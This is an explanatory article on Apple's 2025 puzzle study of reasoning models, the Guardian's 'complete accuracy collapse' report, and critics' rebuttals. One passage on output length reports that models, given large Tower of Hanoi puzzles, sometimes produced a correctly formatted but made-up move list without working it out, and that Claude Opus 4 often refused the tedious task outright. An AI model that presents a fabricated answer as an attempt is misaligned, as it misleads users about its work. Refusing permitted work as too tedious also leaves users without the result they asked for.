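# The Guardian's "complete accuracy collapse" headline and Apple's reasoning-model paper

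## Apple's puzzle experiments, June 2025

On 9 June 2025 the Guardian reported a study by Apple researchers under the headline "Advanced AI suffers 'complete accuracy collapse' in face of complex problems, study finds". The study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), had appeared two days earlier. The researchers gave several leading AI models four kinds of logic puzzle, made each puzzle larger step by step, and recorded the size at which the models stopped solving any of them.

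### Language models and reasoning models

The models in the study are large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn from vast amounts of text and generate text. They read and write in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of a longer one. A model writes one token at a time, choosing each based on everything that came before it. A standard model starts its answer immediately, while a reasoning model (called a "large reasoning model", or LRM, in the paper and the Guardian) first writes out a long series of intermediate steps. Developers train models to do this with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer.

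Researchers call this intermediate text a chain of thought. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI reasoning right for the wrong reasons* (2026) describes such chains as "streams of synthetic text". The tokens in them are called thinking tokens, and Apple's team measured a model's "reasoning effort" by counting them.

By early 2025 reasoning models were beating standard ones on tests of mathematics and programming, and the Apple team wanted to know why. It considered three explanations: the models might have seen more mathematical material of the kind the tests use, they might benefit simply from writing much more before they answer, or their training might have produced an ability to reason. Maths tests are poor at distinguishing these explanations because well-known problems and their solutions circulate on the web and may have leaked into the training data, a problem researchers call contamination.

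The team first compared the reasoning and standard versions of the same models on maths tests, allowing both the same total number of tokens. Standard models give shorter answers, so they could make several attempts with the tokens a reasoning model used for one. The measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is right. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the two kinds of model scored about the same. The reasoning models did better on the 2024 edition of the AIME, an American school competition, and their lead was larger on the 2025 edition. That could mean that reasoning models have a real advantage on harder problems. But human contestants scored higher in 2025 than in 2024, so the newer exam was if anything easier, and the models still did worse on it. That would make sense if some of the 2024 problems had leaked into the models' training data. The exams couldn't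 settle the question, so the team turned to puzzles, where it could put all the rules in the prompt, raise the difficulty without changing the logic, and have a program check every step.

### Four puzzles

The paper uses "complexity" to mean the number of objects in a puzzle, written N. The AI researcher Lawrence Chan pointed out in the June 2025 essay *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* that computer scientists usually use the term for the work needed to find a solution. The distinction matters for the results because the four puzzles differ a good deal in how much searching they require.

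**Tower of Hanoi** has three pegs and N disks of different sizes. All the disks start on the left peg, largest at the bottom, and the player has to bring the whole stack to the right peg. Only the top disk of a peg can move, one disk at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. The prompt that Apple's team wrote contained this solution for three disks:

| Move | Left peg | Middle peg | Right peg |
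| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 3, 2, 1 | empty | empty |
| Disk 1 to the right | 3, 2 | empty | 1 |
| Disk 2 to the middle | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Disk 1 to the middle | 3 | 2, 1 | empty |
| Disk 3 to the right | empty | 2, 1 | 3 |
| Disk 1 to the left | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Disk 2 to the right | 1 | empty | 3, 2 |
| Disk 1 to the right | empty | empty | 3, 2, 1 |

The first three moves clear the two smaller disks out of the way, the fourth moves the largest disk, and the last three put the smaller ones back on top of it. The same recipe works for any number of disks, N. The player moves the N − 1 smaller disks to the spare peg, moves the largest, then moves the smaller disks back on top of it. A player who knows this recipe needs no further insight, but has to carry out a long series of steps without a mistake. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so T(N) = 2T(N − 1) + 1, where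 T(N) is the number of moves for N disks. Since one disk takes one move, T(N) = 2^N − 1. Five disks take 31 moves, 8 take 255 and 10 take 1,023. The team tested up to 20 disks, for which the shortest solution is more than a million moves.

**Checker Jumping** uses a row of 2N + 1 squares, with N red checkers on the left, N blue ones on the right and a gap between them. The two colours have to change places. A checker may slide forward into the gap or jump forward over one checker of the other colour, but never move back. The shortest solution takes N² + 2N moves, or (N + 1)² − 1. Each of the 2N checkers has to advance N + 1 squares, or 2N(N + 1) in all. Every red checker has to pass every blue one, which takes N² jumps of two squares each and leaves 2N squares to cover by sliding. Ten checkers of each colour need 120 moves, against 1,023 for ten disks in the Tower of Hanoi, but a wrong move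 can block the row for good.

In **River Crossing**, N actors and their N agents have to cross a river in a small boat, which cannot travel empty. No actor may be with another agent, on either bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is there too. This old puzzle is better known as "jealous husbands" or "missionaries and cannibals". The boat holds two people when there are two or three pairs. According to the paper's main text, it holds three for larger groups, but critics soon pointed out that a three-person boat cannot get six or more pairs across. Two pairs need five crossings and three pairs need 11. The solutions are short, but at each crossing the player has to choose among several groups of passengers, and most choices do not lead to a solution.

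**Blocks World** starts with N lettered blocks in two stacks and an empty third space. The player can move only the top block of a stack and has to build one stack in a given order. With four blocks, for example, the stacks A-B and C-D (bottom to top) have to become D-B-C-A. Apple's goal patterns always interleaved the two starting stacks, so the player had to take both apart completely. The shortest solution grows roughly in proportion to N, and the team tested puzzles of more than 40 blocks.

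### How the team ran the tests

Most of the experiments compared models within two matched pairs. The first pair was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from the American company Anthropic, with its thinking phase on and off. The second was DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and DeepSeek-V3, the standard model it is built on. In both pairs, the team could read the chain of thought as well as the answer. The team also measured the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini at two levels of effort and of a smaller "distilled" version of R1, trained on R1's outputs. OpenAI does not reveal o3-mini's chain of thought.

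The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per reply. The team collected 25 replies from each model at each puzzle size, with the randomness setting high enough for the replies to differ. The models had no tools, so they could not write and run a program and had to list each move in a fixed format. The team also instructed them in the prompts to include the complete list of moves whenever they explored a possible solution in their thinking.

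A program then extracted the list of moves from each reply, and a simulator played it through. For the Tower of Hanoi, the simulator checked at each step that the pegs existed, that the peg being moved from held a disk, that the disk being moved was on top, and that it was not going onto a smaller one. It then compared the final position with the goal. The solution did not have to be the shortest, but one illegal move or a wrong final position failed the whole answer. "Accuracy" in the paper is the share of perfect solutions, so a reply with 1,000 right moves and one wrong one counts the same as a reply with no right moves.

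Journalists read the June version of the paper. The peer-reviewed version of *The Illusion of Thinking*, from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS later in 2025, uses the same four puzzles, output limit and 25 samples. It adds a third pair of models, QwQ-32B (reasoning) and Qwen2.5-32B (standard), and reports the same three-part pattern of results.

### What happened as the puzzles grew

On small puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or slightly better, and used far fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models were clearly ahead. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero, though the reasoning models began failing only at somewhat larger sizes. With equal token budgets, both kinds still failed on the large puzzles, however the team divided the tokens among attempts. The headline's "complete accuracy collapse" refers to this failure,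 in which a model solves no or almost no puzzles above a certain size.

The pattern is clearest in the Tower of Hanoi results. Claude with thinking solved the 5-disk puzzle almost every time. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who welcomed the paper in his commentary *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, read from the paper's chart that Claude solved the 7-disk puzzle less than 80% of the time and the 8-disk puzzle almost never. OpenAI's o3-mini did no better.

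Some decline was bound to come from the scoring. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will produce a perfect 5-disk solution in 73% of its attempts, but a perfect 8-disk solution in only 8%. But longer solutions at a constant error rate don't explain all of Claude's drop between 7 and 8 disks. An 8-disk solution is about twice as long as a 7-disk one, so a model that solved 70% of the 7-disk puzzles should still solve about half (0.7 × 0.7) of the 8-disk puzzles, and Claude solved almost none.

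A model could also score zero after making many correct moves. In the 10-disk puzzle, Claude's first mistake often came only around move 100. Some attempts at 15 disks went wrong before move 50, while attempts at 8 disks got past move 100. One might expect a player who follows the same method throughout to make the first mistake later in larger puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues took this pattern as a sign that the models do not apply the same method consistently across puzzle sizes. On the largest puzzles, the standard models sometimes got further than the reasoning models before their first error, and the team inferred that a shortage of tokens could not fully explain the failures.

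Claude could solve the 5-disk Hanoi puzzle, which takes 31 moves, but it failed the River Crossing puzzle with three actor-agent pairs, which takes only 11 crossings, and typically broke a rule around the fourth. Solution length alone therefore does not determine where a model fails. Within each puzzle, accuracy fell as solutions got longer, yet the models solved more than half of the Hanoi puzzles that need about 100 moves and consistently failed River Crossing puzzles that need about ten.

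The paper suggests that River Crossing is harder for models than the longer Hanoi puzzle because versions with more than two pairs are rare on the web, so the models had seen few to memorise. Chan's essay disputes this, since the three-pair puzzle is easy to find under its older names, including on Wikipedia. Chan thought River Crossing was harder because it requires searching for a solution, while Hanoi requires carrying out a known procedure. That seems the better explanation. But Chan also found that models did much better when the prompt called the puzzle "jealous husbands" or "missionaries and cannibals" instead of "actors and agents". Sometimes the final answer was right even though the chain of thought had not reached it. Memory therefore does seem to play a part, though hardly in the way the paper proposed, because the solutions were available to memorise and the unfamiliar wording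 made them harder to retrieve.

The number of thinking tokens at first rose with the size of the puzzle. Near the point of collapse, it began to fall as the puzzles got harder, though the models were still well short of the output limit. The team called this "counterintuitive" and interpreted it as a limit on how far reasoning models can scale up their effort. The token counts alone don't establish such a limit, because a model may stop writing out moves for some reason other than being unable to go on.

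Apple's team also extracted every candidate solution from Claude's chains of thought and tested each one in the simulator. With one to three disks, Claude tended to find the right answer early and then produce wrong ones, which researchers call overthinking. With four to seven disks, later candidates were somewhat better than earlier ones. With eight or more, almost no candidates were right.

Two transcripts in the paper illustrate this. In one, a model correctly solves a 2-disk Hanoi puzzle in three moves, then goes over the same solution six more times, partly because of doubts about how the prompt describes the goal. In the other, on River Crossing with two pairs, the model twice rejects a legal position because it loses track of who is on which bank. It then misses a real violation in the third crossing, where the first actor meets the second agent without the first agent present, and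 presents the result as correct. The whole solution has only five crossings, so its length does not explain the second failure.

The team placed most weight on an experiment that added an algorithm for solving the Tower of Hanoi to the prompt, written as short pseudocode, so that the models only had to follow a method. Finding a solution should take much more work than carrying it out, so the team expected the models to solve larger puzzles. The models improved little or not at all, and their accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before. The software engineer Sean Goedecke (2025), in *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"*, read the charts as showing a gain of at most one disk for some models.

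"The Illusion of Thinking" took this result to mean that the models are weak at executing and checking steps, not just at discovering a strategy. Goedecke found the result unsurprising because the Hanoi recipe appears repeatedly in training data and the models already knew it. If they did, the experiment does not make the intended comparison between solving with and without a method. The paper's main observation, that models with the right method still did not carry it through 255 moves, would still hold.

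### What the team concluded

"The Illusion of Thinking" draws conclusions well beyond puzzles. It states that reasoning models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds" and that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". The first claim covers all reasoning but rests on four puzzles and a handful of models. The second is qualified by "may". Goedecke noted that, outside its title, the paper does not say outright that the models do not really reason.

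Iman Mirzadeh, one of the two lead authors, went further in a private message that Marcus published. Mirzadeh pointed to the experiment with the recipe and wrote that, judging from the models' chains of thought, "their process is not logical and intelligent". The team was not arguing that models lack intelligence because they have limits, Mirzadeh wrote, since humans have limits too. The claim therefore rests more on how the models fail, with repeated checks, missed violations and no improvement from the recipe, than on accuracy reaching zero at some puzzle size.

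The wording also varies between versions. The summary on Apple's web page for the paper contains the phrase "crucial questions about their true reasoning capabilities". The same sentence in the NeurIPS version omits "crucial" and "true".

Shojaee and colleagues listed three limitations. The puzzles are "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks" and may not represent everyday problems or ones that depend on knowledge. For most experiments, the team could reach the models only through their makers' online interfaces, so it could not examine what happens inside the networks. The method also assumes that a program can check reasoning perfectly at each step, which is true of disks and pegs but not of most things people reason about. The first limitation bears most directly on the conclusion. A model that cannot write out 255 disk moves without a mistake has a definite weakness, but the paper does not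 show that this weakness extends to reasoning in general.

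## The Guardian's report, checked against the paper

Dan Milmo, the Guardian's global technology editor, wrote the report, which went online on 9 June 2025. Its subheading began "Pretty devastating" and presented the paper as a reason to doubt the race to build AI that matches human intelligence. The newspaper printed the story on 10 June under a shorter headline.

Milmo began with the "fundamental limitations" that Apple's researchers had found in current models, then described the collapse in accuracy. He next reported the comparison with standard models and the finding that reasoning models reduced their effort as they neared collapse, which the researchers called "particularly concerning". He followed this with Marcus's reaction. Milmo did not name the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing until the second half of the report, where he also included the researchers' caveat about relying on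 puzzles, listed models and noted that OpenAI had declined to comment.

Marcus called the paper "pretty devastating" and wrote that anyone who sees LLMs as "a direct route" to a benign, society-changing artificial general intelligence (AGI) "is kidding themselves". Milmo explained AGI as a theoretical stage at which a system can match a human at any intellectual task. Marcus's quotations come from *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, which he posted on Substack that weekend. The Guardian added this attribution about three hours after publication. Until then, readers could have thought he made the comments to the newspaper.

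The report ended with Andrew Rogoyski, of the Institute for People-Centred AI at the University of Surrey, who thought the industry was "still feeling its way" on AGI. Rogoyski argued that reasoning models did well on problems of low and medium complexity but "lose the plot" on complex ones, and that this implied "we're in a potential cul-de-sac in current approaches". Rogoyski called the cul-de-sac only "potential" and limited it to the methods of 2025, which leaves room for other routes to AGI.

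### Claim by claim

Most of what Milmo wrote about the experiments matches the first version of the paper, the one available that weekend.

| Subject | The Guardian's report | The paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main finding | "Complete accuracy collapse" on highly complex problems | "Complete accuracy collapse beyond certain complexities", in four puzzles |
| Small puzzles | Standard models did better | Standard models did better (abstract); "comparable to, or even better than" (results) |
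| Medium puzzles | No comparison | Reasoning models did better |
| Large puzzles | Both kinds collapsed | Both kinds collapsed |
| Effort near collapse | Fell | Fell, most in o3-mini and least in Claude |
| Solution method in the prompt | Models still failed, "in one case" | Models still failed, in the Tower of Hanoi |
| Reasoning models tested | Included o3, Gemini Thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and a distilled R1 |
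| Reliance on puzzles | A limitation, as the researchers acknowledged | "A narrow slice of reasoning tasks" |
| Prospects for AGI | In doubt, according to Marcus and Rogoyski | No forecast; possible "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning" |

Shojaee and colleagues wrote "complete accuracy collapse" in their abstract and "fundamental limitations" in their conclusion, so Milmo did not exaggerate their language. However, the headline omitted "beyond certain complexities", and most readers would take "complex problems" to mean something like a difficult legal case or an engineering design. In the experiments, a complex problem was a larger version of the same puzzle. Claude even failed a River Crossing puzzle with only three actor-agent pairs, which few people would call highly complex.

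The Guardian's report wrongly lists o3 and Gemini Thinking among the models tested. The mistake probably began with the paper's introduction, where Shojaee and colleagues name all four of the Guardian's models, along with o1, as examples of reasoning models. The results section lists the models the team actually ran, and it includes neither o3 nor any Gemini model. The team also wrote loosely of reporting results on OpenAI's "o-series models", which may have added to the confusion, since the only one it tested was o3-mini, a smaller and cheaper model than o3. The paper therefore has no results for OpenAI's strongest reasoning model of the time or for any of Google's reasoning models.

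Milmo's omission of the medium puzzles changed the overall impression of the findings more. The abstract gives the results for easy, medium and hard puzzles in a single sentence, but Milmo reported only the easy and hard ones. Without the medium results, reasoning models seem to have no advantage at any difficulty, because they are worse at easy tasks and useless at hard ones. Rogoyski hints at the missing result when he mentions medium-complexity problems, but his remark comes at the end of the article and does not compare reasoning models with standard ones.

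Milmo made a smaller mistake in describing overthinking. He wrote that the models wasted computing power by finding the right solution to simple problems early, but they wasted it by going on to explore wrong answers.

The claim about AGI is the hardest to judge. Milmo's subheading and opening sentence both attributed the doubts about the AI race to the paper, while the explicit statements about AGI in the report come from Marcus and Rogoyski. AGI does not appear in the paper's abstract or conclusion. The introduction comes closest, with a remark that some researchers regard reasoning models as significant steps toward "more general artificial intelligence capabilities". A fundamental barrier to general reasoning would be a problem for anyone trying to build AGI with these methods, so the inference is natural. But it rests on a sentence that the researchers qualified with "may", and Milmo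 kept the qualification when he quoted it.

The report quotes only these two on the paper, and both took its findings as a serious problem for the industry. The main rebuttals appeared after the report, so Milmo could hardly have quoted them. Lawrence Chan finished a draft of *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* late on 10 June, and by then could point to critical threads on Twitter, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and a reply paper by Alex Lawsen and an AI model. But one objection was already available on 9 June, in the Substack post that Milmo quoted.

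### Marcus's argument

Marcus read the Apple paper as support for two existing criticisms. The first was his own argument, made since 1998, that neural networks generalise well within the range of examples they learned from but tend to break down outside it. The second came from Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, whose studies suggested that a model's chain of thought does not always match what the model does. Kambhampati had also found chains that looked correct but led to wrong answers, and had reported failures like those in the Apple paper in o1, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model.

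Reasoning models mattered to Marcus because the industry had turned to them when training ever larger models began to disappoint, hoping that letting a model write at length before answering would restore progress. Marcus argued that if these models also failed on larger versions of familiar puzzles, the new approach had not fixed the original weakness.

Marcus then moved from the Tower of Hanoi to AGI. He wrote that a bright and patient seven-year-old can learn the puzzle, and that Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, solved it with a program in 1957. He argued that if a billion-dollar system cannot do what first-semester students do routinely, the chances that "models like Claude or o3" will reach AGI "seem truly remote". He named o3 here too, although he had correctly identified the tested model as o3-mini a few lines earlier.

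This step relies heavily on one puzzle. A program that follows the standard algorithm solves the Tower of Hanoi every time but can do nothing else, so solving it is weak evidence about what general intelligence requires. Marcus also called the failure embarrassing because so much code for solving the puzzle is freely available online. But if the models had seen the method many times, an eight-disk tower is new to them mainly because its solution is longer. In that case, the result is better evidence that the models go wrong in long procedures than that they cannot handle an unfamiliar kind of problem.

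Milmo's report left out a weakness that Marcus conceded in the Apple team's argument. People have limits much like the ones the team found, and many also make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. Marcus credited an anonymous account on X with explaining this well.

Marcus answered that AGI should not reproduce human faults. He argued that people invented calculators and computers because they are bad at long, tedious calculations, and that AGI should combine human adaptability with a machine's reliability. It should not fail to carry the one in simple arithmetic just because people sometimes do. He added that humans often fail at such tasks because they lack memory, which should not be a problem for a system with gigabytes of it.

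The answer is reasonable as a statement of what people should demand from a machine, but it changes the standard. The Guardian's report defined AGI as matching a human at any intellectual task. By that definition, a failure that many humans share is at most weak evidence against a model. It is stronger evidence only under Marcus's more demanding definition, which the report did not give. A reader commenting on *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* objected that Marcus's requirements are "inherently superhuman and therefore arbitrary". "Arbitrary" seems too harsh, since the companies themselves promise systems that will outdo people. Marcus, in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, accused them of a "bait and switch" for citing human error when their models fail. But a model can fall short of the companies' promises and still match most people.

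Another commenter on Chan's essay questioned the comparison with a seven-year-old. A child with a wooden toy can see where the disks are and try again after a mistake. The models Apple tested had to write a complete list of moves in a fixed format without an error, and a child with only pen and paper would probably do much worse at that. The comparison makes the models look weaker than the experiment showed them to be.

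Marcus's practical conclusion is stronger than the one about AGI because it follows from the results without any assumption about what intelligence is. He warned that a business cannot hand o3 or Claude a complex problem and count on a reliable result. A buyer who sees a model solve the puzzle perfectly with four disks may conclude that it has learned the general method, only to find that it fails with eight. The post was also less sweeping than its title. Marcus expected LLMs to remain useful for coding, brainstorming and writing for at least a decade, and suggested that other neural network designs, especially ones that work better with symbols and explicit rules, might eventually succeed.

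Within days the Guardian ran an adaptation of Marcus's post as an opinion piece, under a headline that began "When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do" and called for rethinking the hype. Marcus said that more than 150,000 people had read the original, a record for the newsletter, and that the Guardian's editor had reported readers spending unusually long on the adaptation. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists, also republished the post. Guardian readers therefore saw Marcus's argument in both the news and opinion pages. The opinion piece made his case more fully but added no new evidence about the models.

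The software developer Simon Willison was less impressed. In his blog entry *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, which borrows the title of Marcus's follow-up, he described the study as "a more thorough example" of the trick questions that expose failings in LLMs.

### How the phrase spread

"Complete accuracy collapse" soon appeared in other headlines. On 12 June the trade publication Security Magazine published *Advanced AI Experiences "Complete Accuracy Collapse" When Given Complex Problems* (2025). The article lists the same four models as the Guardian's report, including o3 and Gemini Thinking, and also omits the medium puzzles. It repeats the Guardian's mistake about overthinking more clearly, with the claim that models "wasted computing power by correctly solving simpler problems" at the start of their reasoning. Given so many shared errors, the magazine probably worked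 from the Guardian's report, directly or through another outlet, rather than from the paper.

The technology site ITPro went further. Its headline began *'A complete accuracy collapse'* and continued with a "huge blow" for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, although Apple had tested none of Google's models. ITPro treated the findings as covering o1, o3 and Gemini because the paper names them. It also said that the models "were graded highly for each step they took toward the solution" with three disks, but the team's accuracy score gave no credit for partial solutions. It concluded from the failure with the recipe that the limitation is inherent to reasoning models, which one puzzle and a handful of models cannot establish.

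Rogoyski's cautious remark became less cautious as similar claims circulated. Digital Watch's *Apple study finds AI fails on complex tasks* attributed to both Marcus and Rogoyski the view that the findings were "alarming" and pointed to a potential dead end in AI development, but it also reported that reasoning models did well on tasks of medium difficulty. By 11 June, Fudzilla's *Panicking over AI failures, Apple declares it impossible* (2025) was claiming that the Apple researchers themselves had declared a dead end, and that it applied to AGI. Fudzilla, a technology news site with a mocking style, said the models collapsed on anything harder than "a toddler's puzzle book", although Claude had solved a 31-move puzzle almost every time.

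MacRumors' *Apple Research Questions AI Reasoning Models Just Days Before WWDC* (2025), published the same day as the Guardian's report, simplified the paper in a different way. It described the "take-home" as current models relying on sophisticated pattern matching rather than genuine reasoning. The paper's introduction presents this as a question, and the puzzle scores do not settle it. MacRumors also drew attention to the timing, just before Apple's annual developer conference, where observers expected the company to have little to announce on AI. Some readers suspected a motive. Apple's weak position in AI may explain why the suspicion spread, but it does not affect whether the models solved the puzzles.

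The Guardian's omission of the middle result also affected later commentary. *Apple Demonstrates AI Collapse*, a post on the trade blog Sourcing Innovation, referred readers to the Guardian's summary and singled out one "key statement", that standard models did better on easy tasks and both kinds collapsed on hard ones. From this it argued that LLMs were not ready for the work companies were selling them for. Such an unqualified conclusion would have been harder to reach for someone who knew that reasoning models had done better on the medium puzzles.

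The blogger 0x4d44 had the opposite reaction to the Guardian's report, described in the post *One bad apple*. After turning to the paper, the blogger tried the 15-disk prompt on Claude, which wrote and ran a program that stored all 32,767 moves in a file. The blogger concluded that the study was misleading and there had been no collapse. But the models in Apple's study had no way to run programs, so this was a different test. The post also put the collapse above ten disks, although Claude had already failed at eight in the paper.

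Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, published a more careful account in the week after the paper appeared. *Puzzles break advanced AI models, Apple research finds* used the same dramatic phrase and the same quotations from Marcus, but it mentioned puzzles in its headline, correctly named o3-mini, reported that reasoning models did better on tasks of medium complexity, and quoted the researchers' warning about "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks".

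## The rebuttals and the "Illusion of the Illusion" reply

The best-known rebuttal, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, is dated 10 June 2025, one day after the Guardian's report. It is a short comment on the Apple paper by Alex Lawsen, who worked on AI policy at the American funder Open Philanthropy, and Claude Opus, an Anthropic model listed as lead author on the first version under the name "C. Opus". The reply blames the collapse on the tests, arguing that the models had no room to write out such long solutions, that some of the puzzles had no solution, and that the models did well when Lawsen asked them for a program instead of a list of moves. Lawsen corrected a serious arithmetic error in the reply and called the whole thing a joke. The objection about impossible puzzles was still right, and Apple's team later dropped those puzzles.

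### Output length

How many disks fit within the 64,000-token output limit depends on how a model writes out its solution.

The first version of the reply took the prompt's request for complete lists of moves to mean that a model repeats the whole list so far after every move, writing one move, then two, and so on up to the full number, M. That adds up to M(M + 1)/2 moves, or 5M(M + 1) tokens at 10 tokens per move. By this estimate, the models reach their token limit between six and seven disks. Accuracy fell at about that size, so the collapse looked like it was caused by the token limit.

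Readers objected that the models do not write this way and instead go straight to one final list. For the corrected version, Lawsen checked the length of a move with OpenAI's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and made the total proportional to the number of moves. The two assumptions give very different results:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one list | Tokens if the list is repeated after every move |
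| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 63 | 630 | 20,160 |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 81,280 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 326,400 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 5.2 million |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 84 million |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 336 million |

Apple's own data should have ruled out the original estimate. The estimate puts seven disks beyond the limit, yet the models solved more than half of the Hanoi puzzles that take about 100 moves.

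On the corrected figures, no model with a 64,000-token limit can list the solution for 13 disks or more. Twelve disks is doubtful, because a model that writes the list once in its thinking and again in its answer needs 81,900 tokens. Shojaee's team tested up to 20 disks, so these models were bound to score zero on the largest towers. But the limit doesn't explain the failures at 8 or 9 disks. At 8 disks, a model could spend 250 tokens on every move and still finish. Marcus had already made this point in his *Seven replies*, where he called the length objection a "partial truth" that the Apple team should have addressed.

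Lawsen conceded in the corrected version that the collapse comes "well before these theoretical limits". The reply suggests instead that the models stop before they have to, perhaps because they misjudge how much they can write. Its evidence is a model's output that a Twitter user, scaling01, got when rerunning the puzzle: "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

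Lawrence Chan's replication is better evidence for this explanation. When Chan gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the Tower of Hanoi with nine or more disks, the model wrote that the task would take too many tokens to do by hand and gave the correct algorithm. It then produced a wrong list of moves in the required format without working it out. Claude Opus 4, a newer model, often refused to try in Anthropic's chatbot app and described the 10-disk puzzle as "extremely tedious and error prone". This would explain why the number of thinking tokens fell as the towers grew, which Apple's team had interpreted as a limit on reasoning effort. In a passage that The Decoder quoted, Chan called the behaviour "evidence of good judgment on the part of the models".

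The behaviour also affects how to read the scores. Apple's team kept only replies that followed the requested format. A made-up list in the right format would presumably have passed this filter and counted as a failed attempt, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish a real attempt at the puzzle that failed from an answer the model made up with hardly any attempt to solve it.

Shojaee and colleagues answered the length objection in November 2025 by pointing to where the first mistakes occur. At 8 disks, they report that the first wrong move typically comes around move 40 in their answer to critics, but around move 50 elsewhere in the same appendix. Both figures are at most a fifth of the way through the solution and only 400 to 500 tokens into the list. A model that had run out of space would instead produce a correct but incomplete list.

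This answer refutes the claim that the models hit the limit, but not the claim that they gave up, since a model that lists moves without working them out can also make an early mistake. The 8-disk puzzle matters most here because Claude already failed it almost every time, while Chan reported the shortcut only from nine disks. Nobody in this exchange showed that the model had taken the shortcut at eight.

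### Puzzles with no solution

The boat in Apple's River Crossing puzzle holds three people, which is enough to take five actor-agent pairs across but not six. Lawsen cited a 2018 mathematical paper for this known result. Apple's team still scored every attempt at six or more pairs as a failure.

The proof is short. Once there are agents on both banks, every actor has to be on the same bank as their own agent, so each bank holds only complete pairs. The first boat to leave agents on the right bank can bring no more than three, so there are at most three complete pairs there. Someone then has to row back. If all the agents return, the group has made no progress, so a complete pair has to go, leaving two pairs on the right. The boat can keep taking one pair over and bringing one back, but the right bank will only alternate between three pairs and two. The only way to break this cycle is to carry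 all the remaining agents over in a single trip. With five pairs, the three remaining agents fit in the boat, but with six pairs, four remain, which is one more than it can hold.

The reply goes further and claims that models scored zero "for correctly recognizing unsolvable problems", but it quotes no answer in which a model did this. Some models may have noticed that the problems were unsolvable, and others may have written out an illegal solution, but both could only have scored zero.

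In their revision, Shojaee and colleagues restricted River Crossing to fewer than six pairs. They wrote that the best boat size for six or more pairs is four, which "fundamentally changes the problem structure" and makes the puzzle less suitable for testing planning. They did not say outright that the larger puzzles had been impossible, and they argued that the main finding stands because most models already fail with three pairs.

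They are right about that. The impossible puzzles were all larger than the size at which accuracy collapsed, so removing them leaves fewer zero scores but doesn't change where the zeros begin. The mistake is better evidence of how carefully the team checked its tests than of what the models can do. Chan found that models did much better when the prompt used the puzzle's familiar names. This weakens the River Crossing result more than the impossible puzzles do, because it concerns the small puzzles that do have solutions.

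Lawsen also criticized the Blocks World test. The June prompt asked for the "minimum sequence of moves", but the simulator accepted any legal sequence that reached the goal. Finding the shortest solution is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast on every large instance, while a slightly longer solution is easy to find. A model that followed the prompt literally might have been solving a harder problem than the one the team was scoring. This is a fair criticism of the prompt, but it is unclear how much difference it made, because NP-hardness describes the worst cases and all of Apple's puzzles followed one regular pattern. The revised paper's prompt omits the word "minimum".

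Three of the four puzzles had problems, so critics could reasonably ask how much the study showed. Marcus doubted that any of the puzzles was perfect, but argued that their combined results agreed with dozens of earlier papers, including some of his own. His argument makes the general conclusion depend largely on those earlier papers.

### A program instead of a list

Lawsen tested whether the required format was the problem by asking several models to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks by writing a function in the programming language Lua that prints the solution. The full solution has 32,767 moves and would take about 328,000 tokens to write out, five times the limit. The models needed fewer than 5,000 tokens for the program, and Lawsen reported "very high accuracy".

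The reply gives no scores and no number of attempts, and according to a footnote, the budget was too small for a proper statistical sample. Only one of its four models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was in Apple's study, although the reply describes them all as the same ones Apple had used. The other three were Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5.

Even with a larger sample, the test would show less than the number of disks suggests, because a program for 15 disks is the same few lines as a program for three, with one number changed. Writing it correctly shows that a model knows the method and can state it exactly, but not that it can carry the method out. Since the model knows the method, ignorance of it doesn't explain the model's score of zero at 15 disks in Apple's test.

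The Lua test and Apple's experiment with the algorithm in the prompt together suggest that the models had a correct method but could not follow it reliably for hundreds of steps. This weakens the Apple team's broad claims about reasoning but fits its narrower finding about carrying out steps.

The reply ends with the remark that the real question is whether tests can "distinguish reasoning from typing". But listing the moves takes more than typing, because to write move 41 correctly, a model has to track where the first 40 moves left the disks or follow a rule that gives the same result. Whether that counts as reasoning is partly a matter of definition, but it is a skill that the Lua test doesn't test.

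Marcus objected that a model can retrieve well-known code without understanding the puzzle. He compared this to a maths exam in which students have to integrate by hand, although software could give the answer at once, because the teacher wants to find out whether they understand the method. Apple's team used the same comparison in its revision. It is a good reason for testing models without code, but a student who can write a correct general program has also shown a good deal of understanding, unless they memorised it. Memorisation is hard to exclude with a puzzle as famous as the Tower of Hanoi.

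### How a joke became a rebuttal

According to the acknowledgements in the corrected version, Claude Opus did "the bulk of the writing". Lawsen contributed the idea, ran the experiments and noticed the mistake in River Crossing. Lawsen thought Claude deserved to be first author, but the preprint server's rules do not allow it, so the model's name was removed from the author list.

The worst error came from a human who read Claude's draft before publication, though many readers blamed the errors on AI hallucination. The draft had assumed that the token count grows in proportion to the number of moves, and the human suggested that it grows with the square of that number. The first published version also gave five tokens per move but used formulas based on ten.

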